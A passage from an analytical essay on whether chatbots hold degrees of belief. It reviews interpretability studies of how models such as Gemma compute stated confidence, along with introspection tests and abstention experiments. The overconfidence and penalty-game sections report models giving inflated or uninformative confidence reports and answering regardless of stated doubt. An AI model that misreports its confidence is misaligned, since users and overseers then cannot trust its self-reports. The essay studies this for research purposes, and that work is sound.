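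Choices that fit no probability function cause more trouble for a behaviourist, who has to say that the person making them doesn't have precise credences. A mentalist can say that the person has definite states of confidence that conflict with one another.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational things, which fail to meet the standards of rationality, from arational things, which aren't subject to those standards. For example, someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, while a toaster is arational.

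Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pre-training is arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. It is trained to match text in which people contradict one another. If that text supports a claim and its denial about equally often, high scores for both might be the right response. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can give a model's states the aim of being true, and they acknowledge the same worry about raters' beliefs.

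They argue that a state that aims at truth should be coherent, because incoherence reduces accuracy. The philosopher James Joyce proved a general version of this in 1998, and the model with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 illustrates it. The table adds up the model's squared errors, as the Brier score does, and compares the total with a coherent model's.

| | Credences of 0.8 and 0.4 | Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 |
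|---|---|---|
| Fincher directed the film | 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 |
| Fincher didn't direct it | 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 |

The coherent pair has the lower error whichever claim is true. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with lower error whichever claims are true, and no coherent set has such an alternative. Unlike the Dutch book argument, this argument doesn't require a model to care about money or be able to place bets.

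Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this to updating. They say that language models aren't yet subject to a norm for revising credences, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive anything. Developers may change a model's beliefs by retraining or editing it, but then the model isn't revising them itself. This view seems too strict for chatbots. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user who pastes in a film's credits is telling the chatbot something. If the chatbot's states can be about the film at all, it is hard to see why the credits couldn't be evidence.

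If Hofweber and colleagues are right that coherence norms apply to some chatbots, those chatbots can be irrational, but their incoherence would still be hard to interpret. A chatbot may contradict itself because it fails to meet the standard of truth, or because it succeeds at its earlier task of matching contradictory text. To separate the two, they propose training models from scratch on text whose incoherence researchers can control. They report that in an early experiment the model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of its training text, and they think this mostly supports the view that rational norms have some influence on models. But we would expect the same result from a model that has only learned how often people write things.

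Coherence would not prove belief either. A short program could divide each of a model's two figures by their sum, turning 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.67 and 0.33, without giving the model a new view about Fincher. The important question is where the incoherence arises. Suppose a researcher could decode a state that assigned 0.7 to the Fincher claim and 0.3 to its denial under every wording, while the chatbot still reported 80% and 40%. The incoherence would then come from the reporting. If the state itself changed with the wording, there would be no single degree of belief for the reports to express.

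## How a model produces a stated confidence

A chatbot answers "Fincher" and, when a user asks how sure it is, replies "80%." The figure might reflect an assessment the network had already made, either while writing the answer or just afterwards. Or the network might produce a suitable figure only when asked. An assessment made on request could still be genuine, since people often work out what they think only when somebody asks. But an assessment that exists before any request is harder to dismiss as a learned way of responding to questions about confidence.

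### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists have long argued over a similar question about people. A woman might have to say whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. On a first-order account, she says "left" because the evidence for left is stronger, and her confidence is the strength of that same evidence. On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates her choice and can draw on information that the choice didn't use.

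The two accounts differ most clearly over mistakes. If confidence is only the strength of the signal behind the choice, a person who answers "left" can't immediately suspect that she was wrong. A separate evaluation of the choice would let her suspect a mistake, but that evaluation may be inaccurate, since people tend to overrate an option because they chose it.

In a language model, first-order confidence would come directly from the token probabilities that produced the answer. If the network gave "Fincher" a probability of 0.8, its stated confidence would be about 80%. Second-order confidence would come from a further computation of how well "Fincher" answers the question, and could differ from the token probability.

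### Finding the assessment inside a network

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and four colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, looked for this computation in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered several thousand trivia questions from TriviaQA, getting 77% right. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The labels had an average calibration error of 12 percentage points and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

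The two positions that matter in this prompt are the line break after the answer and the final colon, where the network produces its label. At each token, the network can use only that token and the ones before it, so at the line break it has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the network assesses an answer only when asked, there should be no information about confidence at the line break to interfere with.

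Kumaran and colleagues interfered with it in five ways.

**Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations. The direction came from comparing 25 questions that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" with 25 that it had rated "No chance", all of which it had answered correctly. Adding the direction at the line break raised the confidence that Gemma then reported, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, mainly in layers 30 to 35, but had no effect at the token just after the line break.

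Patching damages a computation and then restores one piece of it. When the researchers replaced the answer with an uninformative average, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations only at the line break. In layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while the same repair one token later recovered none.

**Noising** replaces the activations at one position with an average from other questions. Doing this at the line break disrupted some of the confidence reports, so the network normally uses the activations there to produce them.

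The most persuasive evidence comes from swapping activations between questions. The researchers took the line-break activations from a question Gemma had answered with low confidence and inserted them into one it had answered with high confidence. Its reported confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Swaps in the other direction raised it. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence caused only the disturbance that any foreign activations would cause. So the line-break activations carry a level of confidence that the rest of the network can use even when it comes from a different question.

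**Attention blocking** stops one token from drawing on another, which can show the route that information takes. The researchers used a shorter prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from drawing on the line break changed up to 21% of the reports. Blocking it from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control test. Blocking the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

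Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the network assesses its answer automatically, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when someone asks. They describe this as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. In the longer prompt, stopping every later token from drawing on the answer changed 70% of the labels. When only the line break could draw on it, 40% still changed, so much of the information must travel some other way.

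#### More than the probability of the answer

The stored assessment appears to contain more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. If it were only such a summary, a first-order account could still be correct. Kumaran and colleagues calculated six such summaries, including the average probability, the lowest and that of the first token. Together the six accounted for 10% of the variation in reported confidence, and adding the activations at the line break raised that by 38 percentage points.

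The researchers also intervened at the token just before the answer, where the network had produced the answer's first word. A first-order account predicts that changes there would affect the report, but steering, patching and noising had no effect. This favours a second-order account. It doesn't quite exclude a first-order one, because the six summaries cover only the answer Gemma gave and leave out how close "Coppola" came to being chosen instead of "Fincher".

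Gemma seems to evaluate its answers separately, but using more information did not make its confidence reports more accurate. Its confidence labels separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so the token probabilities would be slightly more useful for catching its mistakes.

The line break had the same role when the researchers asked for percentages, and when they used maths problems or MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. It also had this role in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and in Magistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral that writes out its reasoning before it answers, except that adding noise at the line break made no difference in Magistral, apparently because the same information was spread along the written reasoning. The researchers did not vary the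 wording of the request within each format. They also did not ask a model to speak cautiously or boldly, so it is unclear whether playing a character changes the assessment or only the label.

### A circuit that inflates confidence

Models often report high confidence in wrong answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly the model favored high numbers over low ones before it picked a number, the researchers subtracted the average logit of a set of low numbers from that of a set of high ones.

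Zhao and colleagues then took the questions that a model had got wrong, replaced its answer with the correct one and measured its leaning towards high numbers again. In some cases, the correct answer made the model much less confident. They used these cases to trace which parts of the network had been keeping its confidence high. In Qwen, about 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the leaning. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same for different sets of questions.

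The researchers tried other replacements to find out what this circuit responds to. In one case, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| What replaced the model's answer | Example | Average change in the leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
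| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell by about the same amount whatever the new answer was. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its confidence is in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true. They add that the circuit that produces the stated confidence has little in common with the one that retrieves the fact. Only about three of the ten most important components in each are the same.

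But a person who wrongly believed that Feilden was an architect would respond in much the same way. She would be less confident in "politician", "priest" and "board game" than in "architect", because she would think all three were wrong. A circuit whose output doesn't depend on the truth might therefore still reflect a false belief. Zhao and colleagues had also selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and the ten components most important to that rise included none of the ten in the overconfidence circuit. So the table doesn't show that the models' stated confidence is generally unrelated to the truth.

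Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence expresses belief. The researchers calculated one correction for the circuit's main components and applied it to every question, whether or not the model's answer was right. On questions from PopQA, a set about people, places and works, this reduced Llama's average calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02. If one fixed correction removes most of the excess confidence, the circuit seems to add confidence to nearly every answer. The signal it adds confidence to must be informative, though. A milder correction left a larger calibration error, 0.06, but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161, apparently because the stronger correction had removed some useful differences between answers.

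### A good signal and a poor report

Some models give almost the same figure every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Cacioli had preregistered the predictions and analysis. On average, 92% of the reports were 95% or higher, and two models never reported less than 50%. The AUROC of the reports ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Cacioli classed all seven models' reports as invalid, using a screen adapted from clinical psychology, where testers have to recognise patients who tick the same box throughout.

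Cacioli thinks the models have useful information about their answers but lose it when they report their confidence. His evidence for this in the trivia study is indirect. When he averaged the seven models' reports, the averages were lower for harder questions, but this information is in the reports, so it was not lost.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities and activations on 1,000 trivia questions. The model was Gemma 3 4B, a small relative of the one that Kumaran and colleagues used. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, which is close to chance. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probabilities over possible first tokens reached 0.701. Probes trained on the activations reached between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where Cacioli placed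 them. The activations therefore contained much more information about which answers were right than the model's stated confidence did.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason why a model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. It describes two kinds of probe trained on the pretrained version of Qwen 2.5 7B. One predicted how often the model was right, accounting for up to 55% of the variation, and the other predicted the confidence it would report, accounting for up to 85%. The directions they used were almost at right angles, so the network's activations could change a lot along the accuracy direction with little change along the confidence direction. This is weaker evidence of a disconnection than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. A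 later layer could also still compute one quantity from the other.

Differences in how the models were asked may explain why these results differ from those of Kumaran and colleagues, who found reports that drew on an assessment of the answer. Both lines of work included Qwen 2.5 7B. When Kumaran and colleagues showed it a finished answer and asked for one of ten labels, its reports had an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of only 0.06. When Cacioli asked for an answer and a percentage together, at least 72% of its reports were 95% or higher. He also tried the ten labels, but gave the instruction before the model had answered. Its accuracy fell below 1%, evidently because the instruction disrupted its answering.

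So the same network can give fairly informative reports or nearly useless ones, depending on how someone asks. This suggests that the network has a reasonable signal but reports it unreliably. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found could be part of the problem, since it adds confidence at the last token of the prompt, just before the network produces its figure. None of these studies traced both mechanisms in one model, so the circuit may distort the stored assessment in some models and bypass it in others.

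"Signal" may also be too strong a word, since a probe can find information that the network never uses. Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence from several tokens where steering had no effect on the model's stated confidence. The probe that reached 0.837 in Gemma 3 4B may likewise have found information about how hard the question was, which it learned to turn into a prediction when the researcher trained it.

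### What further training does to the report

Some of the overconfidence may come from the training that turns a pretrained network into a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 that found that training on human preferences further inflated stated confidence, and that chatbots were often more overconfident than the pretrained models they came from. They suspect that this training strengthens the circuit, but they tested only models that had already been trained this way, so they can't say whether the circuit existed beforehand.

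Training can also make the reports more informative. In the study of Gemma 3 4B, Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times and counted how many of the ten were right. He then trained it to report 5% confidence on questions where none were right, 95% where all ten were, and figures in between for the rest.

His registered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that it would not learn false answers. Almost all the remaining confidence targets were 95%. The AUROC of the model's confidence reports fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the plan required him to stop. He then dropped the restriction and trained on all 2,000 questions, a step he labels exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a copy of the model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501.

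The new reports were almost all 5% or 95%. The model was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%. It had learned to sort its answers into two groups, which is useful but not much like having degrees of confidence. The training also reduced the share of trivia questions that the model answered correctly from 57% to 50%. On exam questions unlike those in training, the AUROC improved only from 0.535 to 0.616.

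Such training can make a score more accurate without making it depend on the internal state it is supposed to report. It rewards the right figure however the network reaches it, so a network could learn to give 5% on questions about minor battles without using any assessment of its own answer. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this causal bypass. The report relies on something correlated with the internal state, so changing the state itself would not change the report. They found that ordinary fine-tuning produced such reports. To address this, they altered values inside the network and trained it to report the altered values, which it could not do from the question alone. Models trained this way reported their internal signals more accurately, especially on data unlike their training data.

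The same doubt applies to the Brier score reward, since a network could earn much of it by memorizing which topics are difficult.

### Whether a model knows more than an observer

Researchers can test whether a model's reports draw on anything private by comparing them with an outside observer's predictions. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) counts a model as having privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model with the same outside information.

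The results so far are mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

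#### Predicting one's own mistakes

The most direct tests of confidence measure how well a model can predict which of its answers are right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These figures alone are little evidence that either model can tell Llama's right answers from its wrong ones. Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have scored about as well.

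They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, so that it learned which questions and styles of answer tend to go with mistakes. Its predictions about Llama3-70B had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own confidence scores. The comparison is uneven because only Qwen was trained for the task. But it shows that an outside model with a good record of past answers to learn from can judge a large model's answers far better than the large model can without training.

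Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that tests of this kind can hide a real advantage of using a model's own activations, because different models tend to get the same questions right. If a question is hard for Gemma, it is probably hard for Llama too, so an observer can predict Llama's mistakes from signs of difficulty in Gemma's activations. Using three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, Ashuach and colleagues trained some probes to predict a model's success on a question from its own activations, and others to predict it from a different model's activations. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

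They then looked only at questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the probes that used a model's own activations now did slightly better, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect score. These probes had no advantage on maths problems. A plausible explanation is that any competent system can identify a long calculation as hard, but whether a network has stored the name of an obscure director depends on that particular network. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, the advantage appeared on two of the three sets of factual questions.

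This is the best evidence that a network contains private information about its own chance of being right. But the evidence comes from probes, not from the models' own reports, so it doesn't show whether a model can use that information when asked how sure it is.

#### Wider tests of introspection

Other researchers have tested whether models can report on their behaviour and internal states more generally, and several recent results are negative. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a task in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. In another task, models had to detect when researchers had tampered with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish this from a change to the prompt.

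*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own and each other's responses to altered prompts. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behaviour from records of their past behaviour. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did next, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behaviour from the same records.

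There are positive results too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers were more helpful for predicting what it would do next than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. Some of these models had an unfair advantage because they had written out their reasoning first, but the effect also held for the Gemma 3 models, which had not. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that the leading models have privileged access to how they behave, although success on one task did not simply carry over to others.

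A model may well have private access to some of its states and not others, which would explain why the results differ so much from task to task. Most of the information in a model's stated confidence seems to be available to a well-informed observer, except for a small amount on factual questions that only the model can access.

### What the stored assessment is about

These findings weaken the view that reported confidence only imitates how people talk. The assessment that Kumaran and colleagues found existed before the model was asked for a rating, and changing it changed the rating even though the prompt stayed the same. A sceptic could reply that the model learned from human writing to estimate immediately how sure people would be of an answer, because this helps it predict what they write next. If outside observers could match every prediction a model makes about itself, that estimate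 might contain no information specific to the model. The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions suggests that some such information exists, though nobody has shown that it is present at the line break.

A score expresses a belief only if it depends on that belief. Gemma's labels do depend on an internal state, as the swaps show most clearly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires more before such a report counts as introspective. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, and the influence must stay inside the network rather than pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as one of its own states, not just translate it into words. The experiments on Gemma don't test that last condition, but expressing a belief doesn't require it. A child who says "It's probably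 in the garden" expresses a degree of confidence without thinking about her own mind. Models could fail many tests of introspection and still express credences, if they have any.

It is still unclear whether Gemma's assessment is a credence. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as evaluating how well an answer fits a question. That could be a degree of belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. It could also be an estimate that "Fincher" is the sort of answer Gemma gets right, like the teacher's estimate of a pupil. Or it could be a mark given to answers that people would accept.

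Changing who gave the answer could help distinguish a credence about the film's director from an estimate of Gemma's own reliability. The prompt presented the answer as Gemma's own. A researcher could present the same question and answer as a stranger's, then compare the activations at the line break. A credence about the director should stay the same, because who directed the film doesn't depend on who was asked. An estimate of Gemma's own reliability should change. The researcher could also read off the stored assessments of rival answers, such as Fincher and Coppola. If they are credences about a film with one director, they should not add up to much more than 1.

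Tests like these require access to a network's weights, as did the tracing experiments, which researchers have mostly run on open models released in 2024 and 2025 with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Magistral is the only one of these models that reasons at length before it answers, and it rated itself "Almost certain" about 92% of the time. Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning may assess their answers partly in that text, which anyone can read. If so, a model's stated confidence could depend less on a state stored at a line break and more on what it has just written about how likely its answer is to be correct.

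## Whether confidence guides what a model does

A person who is only 60% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* will probably check before she prints it. Dennett's followers, mentalists and functionalists disagree about what a credence is, but they all expect it to affect behavior in this way. If neither a chatbot's "60%" nor whatever in the model produced it affected what the chatbot did next, all of them would have trouble calling it a degree of belief.

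### Choosing not to answer

The simplest choice to study is whether a model answers a question or declines. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues examined this choice in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions with four options, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Their main results come from GPT-4o, and they repeated most of the work with Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

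In the first phase, the models had to pick one of four answers, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded two confidence scores for each answer. One was the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's success rate on other questions. The other was reported confidence, which the model gave separately by choosing one of ten labels. The models had not yet been told they could decline to answer, so that option could not have influenced either score.

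The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o chose it on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. It abstained more often when its first-phase token probability had been low. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to these choices and estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold.

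A question's difficulty might have affected both confidence and abstention. To check this, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also measured how easily Wikipedia searches turned up relevant text, and summarised each question's wording and topic in ten numbers. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these measures. GPT-4o was therefore probably not just avoiding hard questions or certain subjects, although the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in wording and topic. Confidence by itself predicted abstention only modestly, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing from the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction.

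In the third phase, the researchers compared Gemma's activations on questions where it leaned strongly towards an answer with its activations on questions where it leaned only slightly. They then used the difference to steer its activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering, on 66.5% when steered as far as possible towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

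In the last phase, the researchers told the models to estimate privately how likely their answer was to be right, and to give it only if the estimate was above a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Otherwise, the models were to abstain by outputting "5" to request advice from an all-knowing model. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the answers it still gave were more often right. Its first-phase confidence and the threshold had about equal influence on whether it abstained.

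| Model | Share abstained in phase two | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Threshold at which it withheld half of its 80%-confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

A model that applied the rule exactly to its rescaled token probability would have 80% in the last column. DeepSeek came close, while GPT-4o already withheld half of these answers when the prompt asked for only 46% confidence. The differences between models aren't evidence that they lack credences, since they may reflect different attitudes to risk.

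### How much of the effect the design built in

The steering result is the most striking, but what it shows depends on how the researchers chose the steering direction. For each question, they subtracted the probability Gemma gave the abstention option from the probability it gave the best real answer. They then compared 25 questions where this gap was large with 25 where it was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction didn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also balanced the option numbers so that the direction wouldn't represent a particular number, such as "option 2".

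It could still have represented "not option 5", the option to abstain, rather than confidence. That option had an average probability of 12% in one group and 27% in the other, and pushing Gemma away from it would reduce abstention even if Gemma had no state of confidence. The best answer's probability differed more, at 64% and 29%, but because the options compete for the same 100%, we can't tell from these figures which difference reduced abstention.

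The same problem affects the analysis of how steering worked. Steering might have changed Gemma's confidence or the policy that turns confidence into a choice. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among possible routes, and attributed 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to policy. They measured the change in confidence as the best answer's gain in probability minus the abstention option's gain. But Gemma always output the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was the most probable. Their measure of confidence was therefore almost the choice itself, and it is unsurprising that most of the effect passed through it. The share rose to 71.0% when they took question difficulty into account. That adjustment addresses the concern that hard questions respond differently to steering, but not the overlap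 between measured confidence and choice.

Kumaran and colleagues defend their direction by arguing that researchers should take steering directions from the setting in which they will use them. This helps researchers find a direction that changes the model's choice, but does little to show what that direction represents. A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids much of this problem. Kumaran steered Gemma 4 31B along a direction associated with its reported confidence, taken from activations recorded before the model had seen any option to abstain. The direction therefore could not have represented that option, but steering along it still changed how often the model abstained.

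The choice of models and prompts also affects how far the results generalize. The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. In the last phase, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time under the original prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, where no answer can satisfy the rule. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold. Choosing a prompt this way helps ensure that the threshold has an effect, but not that confidence does, so it doesn't undermine the finding that Gemma declined its less confident answers. The experiment gives less support to the broader claim that language models use confidence to decide whether to answer, since one of the five models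 hardly ever declined and another followed the rule only under some wordings.

In the second phase, the prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options. A model could have chosen option 5 because it was fairly sure that all four answers were wrong. Adding the option and the warning also changed which of the four answers GPT-4o ranked highest on 18% of questions, though being allowed to decline to answer shouldn't affect how strongly a model believes that a particular person won an award.

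The 77% threshold depends on how the researchers rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities and on what else they included in their statistical model, so it shouldn't be read as a degree of belief at which GPT-4o decides to answer. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers divided the model's logits by 4.1. If only two options are in contention, a rescaled 77% corresponds to a raw probability of 99.3%. The coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues report for confidence alone put the threshold at about 56%.

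Rescaled probabilities predicted abstention better than raw ones in all four models. The researchers suggest that rescaling measures a model's internal confidence more accurately. Raw probabilities may instead have predicted worse because they cluster near 100%, which makes them hard to use in the kind of curve the researchers fitted. Under either explanation, the models tended to decline the questions on which their probabilities were less decisive.

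### Reported confidence and the decision to commit

Token probability and the choice to abstain both come from the network's next-token probabilities, so a connection between them is not very surprising. Reported confidence is more interesting because the models gave it in answer to a different question. In all four models, reported confidence helped predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probability and their other measures.

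Reported confidence generally helped predict when a model would abstain, even though it was worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability. Gemma's reported confidence, with an AUROC of 0.53, was barely better than chance at identifying right answers, yet it predicted the model's abstentions in the second phase better than token probability did. The exception was DeepSeek in the last phase, where reported confidence added almost nothing to the prediction.

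We'd expect roughly this if the reports expressed credences that were often mistaken, since an overconfident person still acts on her confidence. But the reports might instead express something less like belief, such as a readiness to stand by an answer regardless of how likely it is to be right.

Kumaran's later study examined this possibility in eight models, four of which wrote out their reasoning. Each model answered a question and reported its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and type of report. Token probabilities showed no such gap on average.

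The gap alone proves little, because any credence that guided action would produce one like it. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings will predict its withdrawals perfectly but predict its mistakes only as well as its knowledge allows. Kumaran recognised this problem and removed the part of the reported confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models that didn't write out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted withdrawals (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that reported confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of being right.

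However, a false belief could produce the same result, as with the overconfidence circuit. The analysis compares confidence with correctness, so it can't distinguish a readiness to commit to an answer from a mistaken belief that the answer is right.

Another experiment gives more reason to doubt that the reports are simply credences about the facts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers added up the models' confidence in the four options, which should total 100%. Depending on how they measured confidence, the average totals were between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's, and between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own.

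A model might reasonably give its own answers higher confidence than a user's, but this can't justify a total of 198% across four options when at most one is right. Both abstention studies asked for confidence in an answer that the prompt described as the model's own, so the confidence they recorded is probably inflated in the same way to some extent. Uniform inflation would not change how a model ranked its answers. If the inflation varied between questions, it could account for some of the variation in confidence that predicts whether a model commits to an answer but not whether the answer is correct.

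### Information that a network has but does not use

If a single credence lies behind both the report and the choice, researchers should be able to find a state that affects both. In the four-phase study, Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activations just before it gave its first-phase answer. The probe accounted for 39% of the variation in the confidence Gemma later reported and 58% of the variation in its rescaled token probability. A probe trained on activations from the end of the question, before the options appeared, could predict neither. The researchers suggest that both scores partially reflect one richer internal state.

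But a network does not necessarily use the information that a probe finds. In their other 2026 study, which traced how Gemma produces a stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe at the token just before the answer accounted for about 20% of the variation in reported confidence, but they could not change the reports by intervening there. At the line break after the answer, a probe accounted for about 75% of the variation, and interventions did change the reports. So the token before the answer carried some information about the later report, but Gemma apparently did not use the information at that token to produce the report.

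In one of the two studies, Gemma could compare four options in the prompt before choosing an answer, which it couldn't do with the other study's open trivia questions. Its reported confidence on multiple-choice questions might therefore depend more on what happens before it answers. The four-phase study doesn't settle this, because the researchers measured abstention, not reported confidence, when they steered Gemma at that point.

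The state that determines whether Gemma answers might differ from the state it later reports, which would be a problem for the view that a model has one credence in each answer. The activations just after the answer are a better candidate for a common source. They affect reported confidence, and Kumaran's steering result suggests that they also influence the decision. In Gemma 4, he could use them to predict whether the model would later stand by its answer, before it had seen the option to withdraw. The AUROC for that prediction was 0.94, compared with only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was right.

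### When mistakes become expensive

The penalty game described earlier tests whether a model also takes the stakes into account. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran it on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer.

The models hardly ever abstained, whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the researchers checked how often each model made the better choice between answering and abstaining, given its stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, the rate ranged from 12% to 62%. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51%, though at these penalties answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. The researchers divided scores by the penalty plus one to make them comparable across penalties.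 On this scale, GPT-5-nano's average score would have risen from −0.688 to −0.004 if it had followed its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference to any of them.

The match does not measure how good the reports are, since a model that always claimed 100% confidence and always answered would match perfectly. The version of DeepSeek V3.2 that reasons before answering had the lowest match, 12%, partly because it reported more doubt than most, with confidence averaging 76%, but failed to act on that doubt.

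Wang and colleagues point out that a model's real confidence might differ from the figure it states and fit its decisions better. With a penalty of 100, though, the models' real confidence would have to be above 99% on nearly every question to fit their decisions, in an exam that they mostly failed. The models might also have credences but be indifferent to points, or answer regardless because of their training. In either case, an interpreter could not infer a credence from these choices.

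Stated confidence also stayed about the same as the penalty rose. This doesn't show whether it expresses a credence or a readiness to commit, because the models' willingness to answer didn't fall either. If willingness had fallen while stated confidence held steady, that would be evidence that stated confidence expresses a credence, since a higher penalty is a reason to be more cautious but not to doubt who directed a film.

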